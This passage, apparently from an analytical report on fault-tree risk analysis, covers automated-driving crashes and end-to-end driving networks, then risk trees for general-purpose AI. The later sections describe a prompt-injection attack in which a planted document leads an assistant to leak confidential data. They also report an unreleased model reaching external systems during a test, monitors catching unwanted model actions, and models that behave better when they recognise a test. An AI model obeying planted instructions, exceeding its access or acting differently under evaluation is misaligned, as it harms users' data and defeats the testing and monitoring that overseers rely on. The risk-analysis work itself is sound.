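| School buses | | | ✓ | ✓ |
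| Flooded road | | | | ✓ |
| Freeway roadworks | ✓ | | | ✓ |

A miss contributed to three of the eight cases, a wrong prediction to four, and a wrong or missing rule to five. The rule was missing in Tempe and in the dragging. In the other three, the car had a rule, but it required too little or prioritized the wrong thing. Unstable output over time contributed to Tempe and to Cruise's first impact, and the Waymo filings are too brief to exclude it elsewhere.

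The failures also clustered, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. Two cars hit the same truck, and seven entered closed lanes on the same day.

### Room in the tree, and hindsight

A defender of fault trees can reply that a well-made tree can include all of this. The valet parking tree already has branches for a wrong class and for planning, and a team using the PEGASUS keywords could have asked what happens when the tracker passes on no history. Trees that model errors over time can represent a class that keeps changing. The analyst also doesn't have to imagine the whole sequence, because the gates combine the events.

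This reply is convincing for Tempe. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company itself had chosen to suppress braking, switch off Volvo's system and, about five months before the crash, remove the second operator. Even without probabilities, a tree that listed these choices would have shown how few safeguards remained to keep a classification error from causing a collision.

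The claim that a tree would have contained the crash is less convincing for the other events, because anyone can add a branch after reading the investigation. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical", and Waymo called the towed pickup's configuration "exceptionally rare". Both descriptions are fair if the event is defined narrowly. But Koopman points out that the pedestrian might also have run back across the Cruise car's lane to avoid the Nissan. An analyst could have included "pedestrian returns to the lane" or "person is under the car" without foreseeing a hit-and-run. A tree is less likely to have contained the pole collision, since few analysts would list the absence of other obstacles as a cause.

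A fairer test would give analysts only the design documents from before a crash, then record whether they drew the relevant branch and how many branches they drew that never mattered. Even a correct branch does not prevent the failure by itself. Waymo knew about closed freeway lanes by June 2026 at the latest, and its cars were still entering them in November.

### The failures that nobody published

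These cases are a poor sample of how automated cars fail, because they became public only after somebody was hurt or a company filed a recall. No report appears when a camera misses a pedestrian but the lidar detects them and the car brakes, or when a fault tree leads engineers to fix a weakness before release. The public record therefore over-represents failures that got past the analysis, whatever the method, and the three misses in these eight cases can't be used to estimate reliably how common misses are.

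The sample also leans towards cars with lidar. Failures to detect an object at all may matter more for cars that rely on cameras, which is the concern behind the US inquiry into Tesla's performance in poor visibility. Late detection may turn out to matter even in Waymo's crashes. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, describes the scene but gives no technical cause.

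A company's own crash record can be just as misleading. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had logged 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in none of them had the test car hit a pedestrian. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind, which makes Uber's fear of needless braking easier to understand.

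## What can be analysed when one network drives the whole car?

In the Tempe crash, the software discarded the pedestrian's movement history every time it changed her label. It was following a rule that engineers had written at the boundary between two components. End-to-end driving removes most such boundaries. Developers train one network as a whole to turn sensor data into a path for the next few seconds, or directly into steering and braking. The network learns mainly by imitating recorded human driving.

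This also removes events from the fault tree. The first tree below is for a car with separate components and the second for a car with a single network:

```
Car does not brake for a pedestrian (separate components)
└─ OR
   ├─ detector does not report the pedestrian
   ├─ prediction keeps the pedestrian on the pavement
   ├─ planner chooses a path through the pedestrian
   └─ brakes or computer fail

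Car does not brake for a pedestrian (one network)
└─ OR
   ├─ network chooses a path through the pedestrian
   └─ brakes or computer fail
```

In the first tree, engineers can test the detector alone by comparing its object list with labelled recordings. In the second, the network's basic event is nearly the same as the top event. An analyst can still use an inhibit gate to make low sun a condition of that event, but can't tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and drove on, and these two failures may need different remedies.

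How much is lost depends on the design. A fully opaque network outputs only a path or controls. Other networks have recognisable stages for detection, mapping and planning, which pass learned features (long lists of numbers) to each other. Developers train these stages together by minimising a combined error, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) writes as

L = L_perception + β · L_planning,

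where β sets how much planning errors count. Such a network can still output a list of objects, but its planner may also use information that never reaches the list. A third group, vision-language-action models, writes a short explanation as well as a path.

Developers of end-to-end systems reply that hand-designed interfaces also cause failures. An object list might reduce a person at the kerb who is glancing over their shoulder to a box, a class and a speed, so the planner receives no information about the glance. The discarded history in Tempe supports this argument. However, a network can keep its object outputs without forcing every decision through them, and doing so did not reduce driving performance in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026). A planner also trained to recognise objects and road layout scored 83.6 on a composite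 driving measure, against 82.6 without that training.

### Testing the whole car in each scenario

One substitute for the lost event is a vehicle-level event for each scenario, such as "car does not brake for a pedestrian in low sun". Analysts can use these events without access to the network's internals, but they need far more data.

The original pedestrian tree uses miss rates of one in 100 for the camera in glare and one in 1,000 for the radar. Under the zero-failure bound, supporting those rates takes about 300 and 3,000 clean encounters. If one network takes in both sensors and outputs only a path, engineers have to test the combined rate of one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean encounters in glare. With a pedestrian encounter every 20 hours and 2% of encounters in glare, that means 300 million hours of ordinary driving. This comparison overstates the modular car's advantage, because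 its smaller tests are enough only if the two sensors' misses are independent.

Staging the scenario avoids the wait and is the only practical way to get enough dangerous scenes. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that puts such scenes at less than 0.03% of driving time, or about one second per hour. But a network that drives from camera images needs realistic images, and these are slow to generate. The paper's video generator took 1.4 hours on a graphics processor to produce 5.4 seconds of video from six cameras. At that rate, 300,000 encounters would take 420,000 processor-hours. The result would also be of little use if the artificial glare did not affect the network as real glare does.

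Scenarios chosen for one network may not suit another either. Seyam and colleagues searched for manoeuvres by another vehicle that would make a particular planner crash. Against the planner DiffusionDrive, the search found mostly vehicles cutting in. Against SparseDrive, it also found oncoming vehicles and vehicles braking ahead. Retraining each planner on 50 scenes from its own search roughly halved its collision rate in a separate simulator, from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive. When DiffusionDrive was retrained on SparseDrive's scenes instead, it improved only about a third as much.

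### Do the object outputs explain the crashes?

If a network still lists the objects it detects, an analyst might put "object missing from the list" back into the fault tree. Seyam and colleagues checked how often this event preceded a simulated crash and found that the network had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's.

Their definition of detection is lenient, since it requires a recall of only 0.5 at distances between 5 and 35 metres. A network could therefore miss the vehicle half the time, perhaps when detection matters most, and still count as having detected it. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the share for DiffusionDrive falls to 89.3%. The retraining is better evidence that planning was at fault, because it changed only the planning layers.

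The published shares also allow a comparison of DiffusionDrive's crash rates with and without a detection:

| Other vehicle | Crash rate if detected | Crash rate if missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 8% | 0% |
| Oncoming | 56% | 79% |
| From the side | 50% | No misses |
| All | 30% | 17% |

Overall, the car crashed less often when its object output had missed the other vehicle, because most misses involved stationary vehicles, which the car avoided anyway. It may have detected them late but in time, or its planner may have reacted to features that were missing from the object output. With oncoming vehicles, a miss made a crash more likely. An analyst who entered the pooled rates would wrongly conclude that missing objects makes the car safer. Each scene contained one threatening vehicle and no threatening pedestrians, so the scenes give no figure for the pedestrian tree.

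Advani, Hogale and Kumar asked whether a network's internal features can be used to warn of a bad plan (*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They trained small monitoring networks on a planner called VAD and scored each by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Failure of the plan | Internal planning features | Speed and other vehicle data, route command and planned path |
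|---|---|---|
| Averages over 2 m from the human driver's path | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| Touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| Passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 |

The network's internal features predicted failures, but information available outside the network predicted them at least as well, and combining the two brought no clear improvement. A monitor that used the network's internal data on 32 nearby road users scored only 0.697 for close passes, the failure that matters most for the braking tree. A monitor that looked for unusual camera input had no predictive value, scoring 0.500 on a combined measure of large deviations and collisions.

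The best monitor would not reduce the tree's result by much. On the combined measure, 31.4% of plans failed. If the car rejected the fifth of plans that this monitor rated riskiest, 17.1% of the rest would still fail, so the monitor would catch about 57% of failures. In a fault tree, this multiplies the network's failure probability by 0.43, but the car has to reject one plan in five. Advani and colleagues also tested the plans against recordings, and the car never drove them. A plan that differs from the human driver's by two metres may be safe, and the car might have corrected a bad one half a second later.

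### Does the plan depend on the listed objects?

An object list can be accurate and still have little effect on the driving. Engineers can check this by changing what the network perceives and seeing whether the planned path changes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) sets up such a test for six driving networks. It removes a pedestrian from the image and measures how far the planned path moves, then does the same for a large change that should not matter, such as different lighting. If a network takes proper account of the pedestrian, its path should move much more when the pedestrian is removed.

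In published tests, plans depend on other road users, but not always on the right ones. *CausalVAD* (2026) added strong noise to the features that describe other road users, which raised the collision rate of a small version of VAD from 0.44% to 1.87%. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) removed road users one at a time from SparseDrive's input. The 64 that mattered physically had an average influence of 0.041 on the plan, compared with 0.056 for 150 that the method had flagged as irrelevant. More than 3,000 background road users had almost none. An error in the object list involving one of those 150 could therefore change the driving even though the object posed no danger, and an analyst would have little reason to include that branch in a fault tree.

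The driving also depends more on some intermediate outputs than on others. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), editing the colour of a traffic light in the information given to the planner readily changed the driving, while editing the map had little effect, perhaps because the network had already learned the road layout from its other features. A safety argument that relies on intermediate outputs therefore needs this test for each one, and again after retraining.

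Written explanations are even weaker evidence. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the reasoning of two models, Nvidia's AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, with text that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths barely changed as long as the model had either its camera images or the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) altered the car's recorded motion and found that the models' reasoning could remain correct while the planned path went badly wrong. In one example, the plan was to move off at a red light.

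*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, explains that some models produce both their explanation and the car's path from the same visual features, so the explanation may justify an action it did not cause. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes removing the object that the explanation gives as the reason, to see whether the explanation and the path both change. A fault tree should not count an explanation that mentions the pedestrian as a safeguard until the model passes such a test.

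### A second channel that can be tested alone

A manufacturer can also leave the network opaque and add a conventional channel that detects obstacles separately and brakes if the network does not:

```
Car does not brake for a pedestrian
└─ AND
   ├─ network chooses a path through the pedestrian
   └─ OR
      ├─ second channel's detector misses the pedestrian
      └─ second channel's rules withhold or delay braking
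```

The fault tree again includes a perception event, which has its own test data. As with redundant sensors, testing the two channels separately requires much less data only if they fail independently. If they share a camera, glare can affect both.

BMW's Level 3 design was already arranged this way, with sensor channels that could override the comfort channel. Replacing the comfort channel with an end-to-end network would leave the voting part of the fault tree unchanged. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking could have been the second channel if Uber had left it on.

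Several developers describe designs of this kind. Mobileye has its guardian and fallback systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that its Alpamayo network runs alongside a conventional system, with an evaluator that selects between them. That evaluator needs its own event in the tree, because the conventional system can't help if the evaluator wrongly selects the network. Tests of monitors on VAD suggest that choosing correctly is hard. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that it trains its driving model end to end but keeps readable outputs such as objects and road features, partly so that software can check the planned path. Wayve, a British company, supplies end-to-end software to carmakers, and Nissan announced in 2025 that it would use Wayve's software from its 2027 financial year. An outsider can draw trees for these designs but would need joint failure rates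 to quantify them.

A second channel protects only against the failures it was built to recognise. Emergency braking for obstacles would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses or entering closed lanes.

### Relying on miles alone

Tesla's public statements rely heavily on distance driven. In one post, quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the company wrote that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and added of its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD): "This means FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". At that rate, the fleet would cover the 275 million miles from the RAND calculation in 32 hours.

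But the figure covers the whole fleet, including cars that people drive themselves. It shows how many scenes Tesla could collect for training, not how the network handles them. Even when FSD (Supervised) is engaged, a driver may prevent the crash that would have revealed a failure. Driverless miles can come only from Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 according to an estimate in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). If each covered 50,000 miles a year unsupervised, the fleet would take five and a half years to reach 275 million miles.

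The software would change many times during those years. Replaying old recordings works for testing a new detector but is less useful for a new driving network, which may take a different path. The recording then no longer shows what the car's cameras would have seen. Because the network has no fixed internal boundaries, retraining it to handle glare could also change how it behaves near a school bus. Road statistics can therefore show that a fleet has been safe, but they support the safety of an updated version only with further evidence that the update did no harm.

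### Tesla and reduced visibility

The US investigation of Tesla shows how much an outsider can analyse without a model of the components. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in which FSD was in use and visibility was poor. FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

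NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation on 18 March, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In each of the further crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it.

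In effect, the investigators had found triggering conditions and part of a tree:

```
Car crashes in glare, fog or dust
└─ AND
   ├─ FSD does not react to the hazard in time
   └─ Driver does not react in time
      └─ OR
         ├─ warning software misses the poor visibility
         ├─ warning comes too late
         └─ driver does not respond to a timely warning
```

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for many of the inputs a fault tree analyst would want, including detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, the delay between the start of poor visibility and the alert, and the conditions the system cannot recognise. For the warning software, it asks for counts of correct and incorrect classifications and for the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or dust. The warning software can therefore have its own testable event in a fault tree, even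 if the network that drives the car does not.

The letter also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The pedestrian tree shows why removing radar interests the investigators. Without radar, a camera miss in glare is enough to cause the top event, whose probability rises from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, about 400 times as high. The numbers are invented and the tree leaves out the driver, but any design that loses its second sensor also loses an input to the AND gate.

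The case is imperfect evidence about end-to-end driving. Tesla moved city driving to a single network with version 12, which reached most customers in early 2024, so the fatal crash in November 2023 probably involved older software. Nine crashes are also not enough to establish a rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The July letter requests mileage by month and driving mode but not by visibility, so even a full answer to that request would not be enough to calculate FSD's crash rate per mile in glare.

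Finding the conditions from outside was also slow. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened, and NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request, another 21 months later. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on the crashes and on "Radar Saves Us". The investigation appears to be still open in early December 2026, with no recall.

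Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). These cars have no driver to warn about glare, so the software that recognises poor visibility has to slow or stop the car itself. If it misses the glare, nobody on board can brake.

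## What carries over to risk trees for general-purpose AI?

Chatbots and software agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) run on language models that people use for almost anything. As with an end-to-end driving network, engineers can't isolate a detector and test it alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most capable AI systems as being at an early stage compared with nuclear power, where analysts combine fault trees with event trees. A few groups have nevertheless built risk models of this kind for AI, and some have included numerical estimates.

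### Models and numbers so far

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use fault trees to work backwards from a harm and event trees to work forwards from what an AI system can do. They multiply the steps, for example

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) · P(misuse | capability) · P(harm | misuse).

In one of their examples, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files that an AI assistant searches. The assistant later retrieves the document, obeys it and sends confidential data to the attacker. As a fault tree, with invented probabilities per query, this could look as follows:

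```
Assistant sends confidential data to an outsider
└─ INHIBIT, while a planted document is in the files  1 × 10⁻²
   └─ AND
      ├─ R  search retrieves the document             2 × 10⁻²
      ├─ M  model obeys the hidden instruction        5 × 10⁻²
      └─ S  nothing blocks the outgoing message       1 × 10⁻¹
```

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a leak probability of 10⁻⁶ per query, or an average of one leak every ten days at a company that sends 100,000 queries a day. Wisakanto and colleagues would instead place each step in one of nine likelihood bands, because they consider exact probabilities for unprecedented events falsely precise.

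The research organisation SaferAI does use exact probabilities, with uncertainty ranges. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack as

expected annual damage = attackers · attempts per attacker · P(success) · damage per success.

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, as with a cut set. If AI raised the chance of success in each of five steps from 50% to 60%, attacks would succeed about two and a half times as often. When a step has several possible techniques, an OR gate applies if the attacker can try them all, and a CHOICE gate applies if there is time for only one. With two independent techniques that work 30% and 20% of the time, the step's chance of success is 44% under OR and at most 30% under CHOICE.

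Murray and colleagues considered attack trees, the security counterpart of fault trees, and decided against them. An attack tree describes one network, which may not represent the many others that attackers could target. Data on single networks are also sparse, and experts would have to estimate too many probabilities.

Nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor for ransomware attacks on small companies. According to SaferAI's later article, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the work on this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five different experts. According to the risk models, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

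*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of people with a science degree to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The report equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

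Forecasters can also estimate the total risk directly, without a tree. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several stated abilities. This result looks similar to the tree-based estimate, but the tree covers only lone attackers, and both depend on expert judgement.

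A tree can also support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single false claim can undermine such an argument. A fault tree shows which claims could do so on their own.

### What counts as one demand?

For the car, one encounter was one trial, however many frames it lasted. For an AI agent, an analyst could count steps, answers or whole tasks. An agent that takes 200 steps per task and gets one step in 10,000 wrong will make a mistake in about 2% of tasks. Many of these mistakes do no harm because the agent notices and corrects them, much as a tracker bridges a few missed frames. In a tree about lost data, a better unit is one occasion when the agent could delete something, and the failure is a wrong deletion that nobody reverses in time. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, the unit could be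 one answer that somebody acts on.

The choice can change the failure probability a great deal. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models give three quite different basic events:

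| Requirement | Score | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in a family | 100% | 0% |
| A correct answer on a single try | 96% to 98% | 2% to 4% |
| Consistent success across repeated tries and variants | 85.8% on average | about 14% |

The first figure applies when a user can recognise the right answer and discard the others. The second applies when someone asks once and acts on the answer. The third applies when a process fails if any of several related answers is wrong. An analyst who used the single-try figure for such a process would underestimate the risk about fivefold.

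Most of the drop from the single-try score to the consistency score could come from having more chances to fail. If errors were independent, a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time would get four answers in a row right 85% to 92% of the time, so the lower score doesn't mean that the single-try score was wrong. None of the figures is an error rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The figures are closer to the detector's miss rate in glare than to its average miss rate over all driving.

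### Does trying again help?

Unlike a detector that has stopped learning, a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In the formula for a detector's failure probability, the ones and zeros therefore become probabilities:

P(failure) = Σ q(x) · P(x),

where q(x) is the chance that the model fails on input x, and P(x) is how often that input occurs.

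*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents on satellite images, shows how much of the randomness comes from the model. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 226 questions three times each. It was right every time on 193, wrong every time on 20, and inconsistent on 13. For this model, q(x) is mostly close to 0 or 1, so whether it fails depends far more on the question than on chance, just as a detector's failures depend far more on the scene.

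This makes repetition a poor safeguard. Across all the attempts, the model was wrong 11.2% of the time. The table compares the measured results with what independent errors would give:

| Three attempts at the same question | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0.14% | 8.8% |
| At least one wrong | 30% | 14.6% |

An analyst who put three attempts under an AND gate and multiplied their failure probabilities, as if the errors were independent, would underestimate the probability of failure about sixtyfold. With an OR gate, where one wrong attempt is enough to cause harm, assuming independence would make the estimate twice the actual probability. Some of the 20 questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make the model's errors look more repeatable than they are. Repetition helped a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, a little more. It was wrong in 60% of attempts and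 wrong three times on 37% of questions, compared with 21% if its errors had been independent.

A second model may be a better check than a second attempt by the same model, but it can share the first one's weaknesses. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models long programming tasks. The scores of the two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks and differed by at least 40 points on 14 of them. On the hardest task, however, all seven scored between 2.3% and 2.7%.

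The programming tasks also give partial credit, which a binary event can't represent. Of 699 combinations of model and task, 26 earned full credit in all five runs, and 14 earned no credit in any. The share of combinations that fail is therefore 96% if anything short of five perfect runs counts as failure, but 2% if only five scores of zero do.

A model's estimate of its own chance of success could help an analyst decide what to test first, but it should not be used as a probability in a risk tree. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked mathematical conjectures it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving. Its probabilities were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as success rates.

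### Conditions and exposure when users choose the task

The closest equivalent of an operational design domain is the set of tools, files and accounts that an agent can use, together with the actions that need a person's approval. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "affordances" for this kind of access and the agent's surroundings. Affordances limit what the agent can affect, but not what people ask of it. For example, a company can keep an agent out of the payroll system, but an employee can still paste salaries into the chat.

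Exposure has to come from records of actual use, such as the share of tasks in which the agent reads web pages written by strangers. Exposure can also change when the model improves. Suppose a model fails on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a tenth of its tasks are hard. Its overall failure rate is 3.8%. A new version halves both error rates, so users trust it with harder work, and 40% of its tasks are now hard. The overall failure rate rises to 4.6%.

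Some conditions make general-purpose AI more likely to fail, as fog does for driving perception. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. In *EarthRecord*, the six leading models gave mixed results on 13.7% of mapping questions but only 4.6% of those they could compute from recorded data. The programming task had an even larger effect, with average scores ranging from 2.5% to 69.5%. A tree for a coding agent therefore needs separate branches for different kinds of code. It also needs a branch for task length, because an agent that takes 400 steps instead of 200 has almost twice the chance of a mistake.

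These categories are cruder than weather categories. A model can answer one question correctly and fail on a close variant, so a branch for "questions about pictures" still groups very different inputs together. Unlisted conditions are also harder to search for, because the search can't start from sensor physics.

### The model's error and the missing safeguard

The tree for the planted document separates the model's error, M, from the absence of a barrier, S. This separation carries over well. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by tightening network access, permissions and the isolation of test environments. The incident required both an attempt by the model to reach external systems and a network that allowed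 the connection. Retraining reduces such attempts, but engineers can check what the network allows without knowing anything about the model's reasoning.

Safeguards can also have their own test data. In 2026 OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by recreating a small set of internal situations in which a model had taken unwanted actions. The monitor caught considerably more of these actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. These results help estimate the probability that the monitor fails when the model misbehaves, but not how often the model misbehaves. The monitor may also perform differently in future incidents, which may not resemble the past ones.

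SaferAI's cyber models leave out the branch for safeguard failure. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by using a modified open model, which is the same as setting the probability of safeguard failure to 1. This is a reasonable worst case, but developers can't use the result to estimate how much a better safeguard would help. The biological forecasts do allow for safeguards. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants also estimated how the risk in 2028 would change if particular countermeasures were in place.

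### Where the analogy fails

Unlike fog, which hides pedestrians from a camera by chance, an attacker searches for inputs that make a model fail. The attacker chooses x, so the average over ordinary use no longer applies. Suppose the attacker writes the planted document to match common searches and tests the hidden instruction on a copy of the model. R might rise to 0.5 and M to 0.9. The probability of a leak would then be 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ per query, 450 times as high as before, although neither the model nor the safeguard has changed. If the attacker also instructs the model to disguise the data, S rises as well.

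The zero-failure bound is of little use against attackers. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below about one in 1,000. An attacker who tries 3,000 independent variations at that rate has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it against every copy of the model. An analyst can handle this by counting attacks instead of queries, as SaferAI does, but then has to estimate how many people will attack and how hard they will try.

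A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the main findings and notes that it undermines testing. Suppose a model misbehaves in one situation in 100, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate is one in 1,000, and a larger test only makes the analyst more confident of the wrong number. Car engineers have to worry about unrepresentative scenes, but not about a pedestrian detector recognising a test and changing its behaviour.

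In a car, the analysis ends with a collision, and the impact speed roughly indicates how severe the injuries will be. Many harms from general-purpose AI have no such endpoint. Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars but acknowledge that cyberattacks also cause psychological and physical harm. Wisakanto and colleagues use six levels of severity and try to trace how a small error spreads, for example when many hospitals adopt the same biased diagnostic system. For an effect such as loss of trust in institutions, it isn't clear when the top event has happened.

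The top event in a risk tree for general-purpose AI may not involve a failure. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish between harm from incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, and harm from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. A chatbot giving a criminal accurate instructions is an example of harm from competence. Greater accuracy would make this chatbot more dangerous, although it would make a pedestrian detector safer.

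In both fields, evidence about one version of a model may not hold for the next. SaferAI estimates risk as a function of benchmark scores, so updating the estimate for a new model requires only a new score. This works only if the scores reflect the abilities that matter. SaferAI acknowledges that relying on two cybersecurity benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

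SaferAI bases its case for rough numbers on the history of nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975 and partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had shown that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident later in the decade began with such events. Writing down the assumptions also gave critics something specific to dispute.

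The cyber models offer a similar benefit. For ransomware attacks on small companies, when attackers had no AI, gaining higher access rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between computers. With the best AI of late 2025, moving between computers was the bigger obstacle. A defender can use that result without believing the total damage figure, although both come from the same nine experts.

A commenter on SaferAI's article objected that modelling helps much more with nuclear plants than with cyberattacks, where multiplying factors such as the number of attackers and the damage per successful attack teaches little. The commenter would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, because a series of narrow questions can miss what matters most. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will attempt it and defenders will spend more to stop it, but SaferAI's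 models hold defences constant and treat the factors as independent. The commenter also warned that when experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, the organisers' choice of model hides the disagreement.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. It conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the gain.

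The human experts' and the language model's estimates for the probabilities of attack steps differed by only 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The estimates therefore agreed most closely for the steps that resemble a fault tree, partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

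Bands make the uncertainty visible but do not reduce it. The highest band in the workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues runs from even odds to odds of one to ten. Multiplying the probabilities of four steps in that band could give anything from 1 in 16 to about 1 in 15,000. That range is too wide to show that a system meets a risk limit, but the tree can still show that all four steps depend on one unnecessary permission.

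SaferAI has not yet compared its models with records of real attacks. It hopes to collect both narrow estimates and direct estimates of the total, and to use the direct estimates to find where the narrow ones go wrong.
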